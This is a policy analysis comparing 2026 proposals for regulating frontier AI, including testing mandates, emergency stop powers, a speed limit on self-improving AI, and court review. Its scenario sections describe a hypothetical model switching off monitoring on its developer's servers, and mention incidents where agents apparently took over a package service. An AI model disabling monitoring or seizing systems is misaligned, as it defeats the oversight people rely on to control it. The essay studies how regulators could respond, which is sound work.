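An AI agency would learn from reports how different companies test for the same danger, how often their forecasts turn out wrong, and which incidents keep recurring. Under ARI's blueprint, findings from developers' quarterly reports on automated AI research would inform the next version of the safety standards. While it is still learning, a new agency would also do less damage by misreading a report than by wrongly blocking a model.

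But six investigators reading company summaries would not learn how to elicit abilities that a model does not normally show, and they would not build the tests that take up most of the budget in the calculation. They would not learn much about incidents either if the definition of an incident were as narrow as California's. An agency that wants to be ready for prior approval has to practise testing unreleased models, as CAISI and the British institute already do, though its early verdicts need not be binding.

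The more serious objection is that if a law postpones the approval requirement until the agency is ready, opponents can easily keep the requirement from ever taking effect by underfunding the agency. Even a reporting rule can stall for years, during which frontier models improve a great deal. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later the government still had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report.

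I think the learning argument has the right order but too loose a timetable. Congress could fund the test builders now, since every form of oversight except after-the-fact notification needs them. It could also set a date by which the agency must either begin binding reviews or explain publicly why it can't. The agency would also need the power to order emergency stops from the first day, long before its staff are ready to judge every model.

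## Mixed designs proposed for frontier AI

Most federal designs published in 2026 combine reporting duties with outside testing and some power to stop a model in an emergency. They differ mainly over who holds that power, what evidence is needed to use it, and how soon a court reviews its use.

None of these proposals is law. Congress had passed no frontier AI statute by early December 2026, and pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for new restrictions are building as the balance of power in Washington shifts. Democrats will control both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

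### OpenAI: compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI's pre-release tests compulsory. The tests would have a deadline, and CAISI could not block a release, so the blueprint needs no appeal procedure. Congress would have to decide which models must be tested and how long the tests may take.

OpenAI's blueprint adds a second check for models that stay inside the company. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine internal deployments, security and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with little human help. CAISI would pass the findings on to policymakers, but the blueprint gives nobody the power to halt internal use. Its incident-reporting rule covers only "deployed models". The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face hack was a research prototype, so the hack might not have been reportable.

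OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework is in place. The most serious criticism comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, which warns that Congress can cancel state laws quickly, while CAISI may need years to develop its tests. California's incident reports could then stop before anything replaced them. OpenAI's wording puts the framework first, but this answers the objection only if "in place" means that the tests work, not just that Congress has passed a law requiring them.

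### Anthropic: a stop power with conditions

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a safety document with each major release and a risk report every six months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would review the risk reports and have access to the company's most capable models.

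Anthropic sets out the power to block models as a range of options for lawmakers. In the main one, an agency could act on any of four violations:

- the company has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards on.

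The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic's framework combines after-the-fact notification with a stop power. A company in good standing could release a model on the day it published the safety document, and the agency would have to respond after the release. The Institute for Security and Technology likens the framework to the FAA's system, but this makes it sound stricter than it is, because an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for a certificate.

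Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent abuse of the power. The agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders itself, with temporary measures available for imminent risks. Lawmakers could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect developers from a repeat of the Fable 5 shutdown, but if government testers found a danger that the company's evaluator had missed, they could not act on it. Anthropic responds that lawmakers can combine the options, and that a government agency could eventually take over the evaluator's job.

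Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for mandatory testing in an essay published alongside the framework. He added that more aggressive rules might be necessary if AI became a greater threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### Amodei: a speed limit on AI that builds AI

By November, Amodei wanted stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the details. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside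 the laboratories with employee-level access, as bank supervisors do inside large banks.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. This waiting period differs from the one in merger control because its main purpose is to slow the process down, whether or not an official reviews anything in the meantime.

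If a company must wait W days before using each new model to help build its successor, it can complete at most 365/W such steps in a year, or about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. OpenAI released a major model about every two months in the second half of 2026, so a limit in this range could already matter. It would matter more if AI sped up development further. However, a company might avoid the limit by building many slightly improved models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

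Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which by the same calculation allows 26 steps a year. During the wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the pressure from investors and competitors. It also cites findings by METR that AI help had nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models were improving.

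Amodei replies that the wait may get longer, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible and might let authoritarian states get ahead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislative plan but calls the standard Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate". More fundamentally, Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to lead on safety by staying at the frontier also encourages everyone else to race. Dario Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leading company can do more to move its competitors towards better practices.

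### The FRONTIER Act: private verifiers and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026, adds duties as developers get bigger. Larger developers must also meet the requirements for smaller ones.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun or completed training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
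| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration, summaries of internal risks |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The bill's main novelty is its verifiers, who would check whether a company follows its own framework, as auditors in Illinois do, but would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would let a verifier consider what the public would lose if a model stayed off the market, but nobody can yet estimate either the benefits or the risk very well.

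No company would need a verifier's permission to release a model. The verifier would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about any problems. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend development, release or internal use of the model. The bill sets out these steps:

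1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
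4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but in most cases no court could review a provisional order before the final one. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for over six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. If courts treated publishing weights as speech, this part of the bill would be open to challenge as a prior restraint.

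The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would seem to rule out another shutdown by export control, but a government could still claim to be acting on a lesser security concern.

The bill's definition of an incident improves on California's because theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase. Under Anthropic's framework, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

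The bill has two other weaknesses. It lets officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, although better algorithms are reducing the compute needed to build dangerous models. It also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. ARI argues that nothing could be worse for frontier safety than a thriving verification industry with immunity for its own negligence. The bill relies instead on licensing, under which a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. Losing a licence is a real penalty, but it would come after the harm and would not help the victims.

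The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Courts might have to decide whether the word "new" exempts California's existing law. If it doesn't, the gap that the Institute for Security and Technology feared could open as soon as the bill becomes law, because the federal incident portal isn't required until 180 days later.

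### ARI: emergency orders that expire

ARI's August blueprint would involve a court much sooner. A senior official could order a company to halt a model's development, internal use or release, or to recall a model already on sale. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government asked, the order would stay in force during a fast-track case, but only for a fixed period. The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

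Critics could object that three days is very little time to build a case about a technology few judges understand, but ARI argues that officials could usually rely on evidence from government examiners, who would already be testing each developer's models and inspecting its practices. Every safety framework would also have to state in advance when the company must stop.

ARI's proposal goes further than a standard emergency power in one respect. If there is a disagreement, for example over whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI thinks development or deployment should halt until it is settled. While that part of the model's safety was in dispute, the developer could no longer proceed just because the agency had not acted. This comes close to prior approval, and a cautious examiner could use it to hold up a safe model for a long time. ARI limits this risk by tying agency decisions to criteria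 in the statute and ending the scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it.

Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and report any major change within four business days. ARI would never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone, which addresses some of the fear that makes companies reluctant to report. But the government could still use the disclosure to tighten the company's reporting duties.

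| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | CAISI evaluation | Company tests | Company report, due by release | Government examination at critical times |
| If officials do nothing | Release after the deadline | Release at once | Release at once | Release, unless the company's framework requires a halt |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody | An agency or a court, after a listed violation | Secretary of Commerce | Named senior officials |
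| When a court can step in | No order to review | Before or soon after the remedy, depending on the option | Usually after a final order | Within days, if the order is to continue |

### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to a November article in *Reason* magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under a ban, unlike under prior approval, a developer can't get permission by presenting good test results.

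*Reason* objects that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That might avoid outlawing today's products, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Vague measurement is a much bigger problem in a criminal law than in a reporting rule.

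### Approving a model that doesn't exist yet

Officials who review a planned training run have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a developer can test a finished model before release. Belfield would introduce that review gradually, moving from advance notice to a risk assessment and eventually to approval. The risk assessment might be a "safety case", a structured argument like those nuclear power plant operators make, covering the capabilities the company expects, its security and its testing plans. Approval would resemble what regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

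Belfield argues that this would add little work, since companies already plan these runs carefully and assess their risks. Waiting for approval could cost more than the paperwork. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over a 30-day review. A company could avoid most of this cost by applying while still preparing the run, or by using the chips for something else.

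The harder problem is that nobody can work out from a training plan how good a model will be at hacking, whereas engineers can calculate a rocket's path from its design. A regulator would have to refuse every ambitious run if it demanded proof of safety before training, and it would learn little if it accepted the company's forecast instead.

A more workable approval would depend on things officials can check at the time. Before the run, they could inspect the data centre's security and agree on a testing schedule with the company. The regulator might allow a run planned for 10²⁷ FLOP to reach 2 × 10²⁶, then require tests before it continues. It would then be judging a partly trained model as well as a plan. Tests at that point would still miss abilities that appear late in training, or only after the company connects the model to other software.

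The 2026 proposals vary widely on training:

- OpenAI's blueprint would require no permission or notice for an individual run, though its assessors would track progress towards self-improvement.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must register before it develops a frontier model, but doesn't have to describe any particular run. The Secretary could suspend a run in an emergency.
- ARI would also allow emergency halts during development, with government examiners already in place to notice a problem.
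- Amodei would require a risk assessment when training starts, and would block training above certain capability levels if safety and security had not kept up.

Amodei's proposal is therefore closest to the later stages of Belfield's sequence. Its capability levels have the same forecasting problem unless testers check them during the training run.

### One model under three designs

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0 and plans to offer it through an API on day 30. On day 20, its testers discover that the model can break into well-defended networks without help. Under the first design, the company only has to publish a report at release. Under the second, it files a notice on day 0 and waits 30 days, during which the authority can go to court to stop the release. Under the third, it applies for approval on day 0.

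| Day | Report only | Notice with a 30-day wait | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority knows nothing | The authority has the notice and any early test results | The authority has the application and can start testing |
| 20 | Only the company knows, and only it can stop the release | The company knows; the authority has ten days to find out and object | The company knows; the authority can withhold permission until it has finished testing |
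| 30 | The company releases the model, and the authority reads about the danger with everyone else | The release goes ahead unless the authority has stopped it | The model stays off the market until the authority agrees |
| After 30 | The authority needs a separate stop power, and customers already have the model | The authority can still sue, but customers already have the model | The company can challenge a refusal or fix the problem |

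Under the second design, a company has a reason to file as early as possible, because filing starts the clock, but an early notice contains few test results. If important new findings emerge on day 20, the authority may spend the last ten days studying an out-of-date file unless the law requires the company to report them. Even if the authority learns of them immediately, ten days may be too short to test the model properly. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 took about three weeks. The law would need a way to extend the review, similar to the second request in merger control.

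Prior approval gives the authority time but doesn't guarantee that it learns of a dangerous ability the company has discovered. A company that expects a refusal has a reason to leave the ability out of its application, and officials might not find it themselves. Prior approval would also delay an identical model in which nobody had found anything dangerous, because officials would still have to finish their tests.

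OpenAI's blueprint would work like the second design, except that CAISI would have no power to object. If the deadline were 30 days and CAISI found the danger on day 20, it could recommend better safeguards, but the company could still release the model on day 30 as long as it published the finding and its own response. Public embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits might well deter a large company, but a smaller one in financial trouble might release the model anyway.

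The FRONTIER Act resembles the first design, with an added power to stop a release in an emergency. If the company's verifier hears of the discovery on day 20 and concludes that it creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must tell the Secretary by day 23. A provisional order issued that day could last until day 68, and the company might wait until day 63 for the result of its hearing. Under ARI's proposal, an order issued on day 23 would end on day 26 unless the government had gone to court. Either order could stop the release in time, but only if someone outside the company found out about the discovery before day 30. A verifier that reports every six months might not hear of it by then.

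### The same danger in internal use

Now suppose the company wants its engineers to use the model for writing code but doesn't plan to release it. On day 20, someone discovers that the model has been switching off the monitoring on the company's servers.

| When the rule applies | Report only | Notice with a 30-day wait | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At public release | The authority hears through an incident report, if the event qualifies, or a later summary | The same, because the company has had no reason to file a notice | The same, because the company has had no reason to apply |
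| At first internal use | The authority knows that use has begun, but may not know about the problem | Use can't begin until day 30, so the behaviour may appear in a contained test | Use can't begin until the authority agrees |

If the rule applies only at release, all three designs give the same result, and the strictest approval system is no better than a reporting law. If the event met the law's definition of an incident, a report would be due by day 35 in California and by day 23 under the New York law or the FRONTIER Act. Otherwise, the authority might first learn of it from a quarterly summary.

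A waiting period before internal use would help only if the company tested the model during the wait. It would also slow development considerably, because companies constantly try out new versions. A narrower rule could apply only when a much more capable model first gets access to important systems.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would be the outsiders most likely to know about the problem on day 20, because they would work alongside the staff who found it. The speed limit would also keep the model from helping to build its successor until at least day 60. The limit would not necessarily stop other internal work, such as writing code for the company's products, so someone would still need the power to suspend such work. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint would both provide that power.

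### Regulatory capture and late triggers

OpenAI and Anthropic are proposing rules for an industry they lead, which leaves them open to accusations of regulatory capture. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used that phrase about Amodei's November plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had already acknowledged the accusation and presented Anthropic's support for regulation as putting caution ahead of profit.

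The accusation of self-interest fits some proposals better than others. A rule that benefits large companies would normally burden small ones, but the duties in Anthropic's proposal apply only to developers with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and opposes any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. OpenAI wants to override state laws on frontier safety, which is more obviously in its interest, although it too rejects blanket protection from liability. It argues that a narrow rule for the most capable models would spare start-ups. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that the tests could still be a barrier for a start-up about to reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays for them.

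Capture seems more likely to happen through the choice of tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its tests for self-improvement with the companies it evaluates. Those companies know the most about the subject, so excluding them would make the tests worse, but they could steer CAISI towards tests their models pass. ARI proposes that developers advise the government, which would make every decision about standards. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators on their rigour and randomly assigning highly rated ones in high-stakes cases, so that a company can't choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer choose its verifier from the licensed list.

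Another common criticism is that the threshold for using the emergency powers is so high that officials would act too late. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as California's, and the Hugging Face hack fell far below them. The best time to stop the tests was 5 July, but an official who had learned that day that OpenAI's agents had taken over a package service could hardly have shown that an imminent event would cause $1 billion in damage.

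The bill's wording may be more flexible than those numbers suggest. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a "foreseeable and material" chance of great harm. On that reading, the chance must exist now, but the disaster can be months away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more, since otherwise the Secretary could suspend almost any very capable model. Congress could settle the question by stating whether a dangerous ability is enough or whether officials must also show that someone is about to use it.

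A high threshold is meant to prevent shutdowns based on evidence as thin as the public case against Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act would have required the Secretary to give at least a preliminary basis in writing, and ARI's blueprint would have required a court petition within three days. The government might have met either requirement with evidence it never made public, but Anthropic would have had a formal way to contest the order, which it lacked in June.
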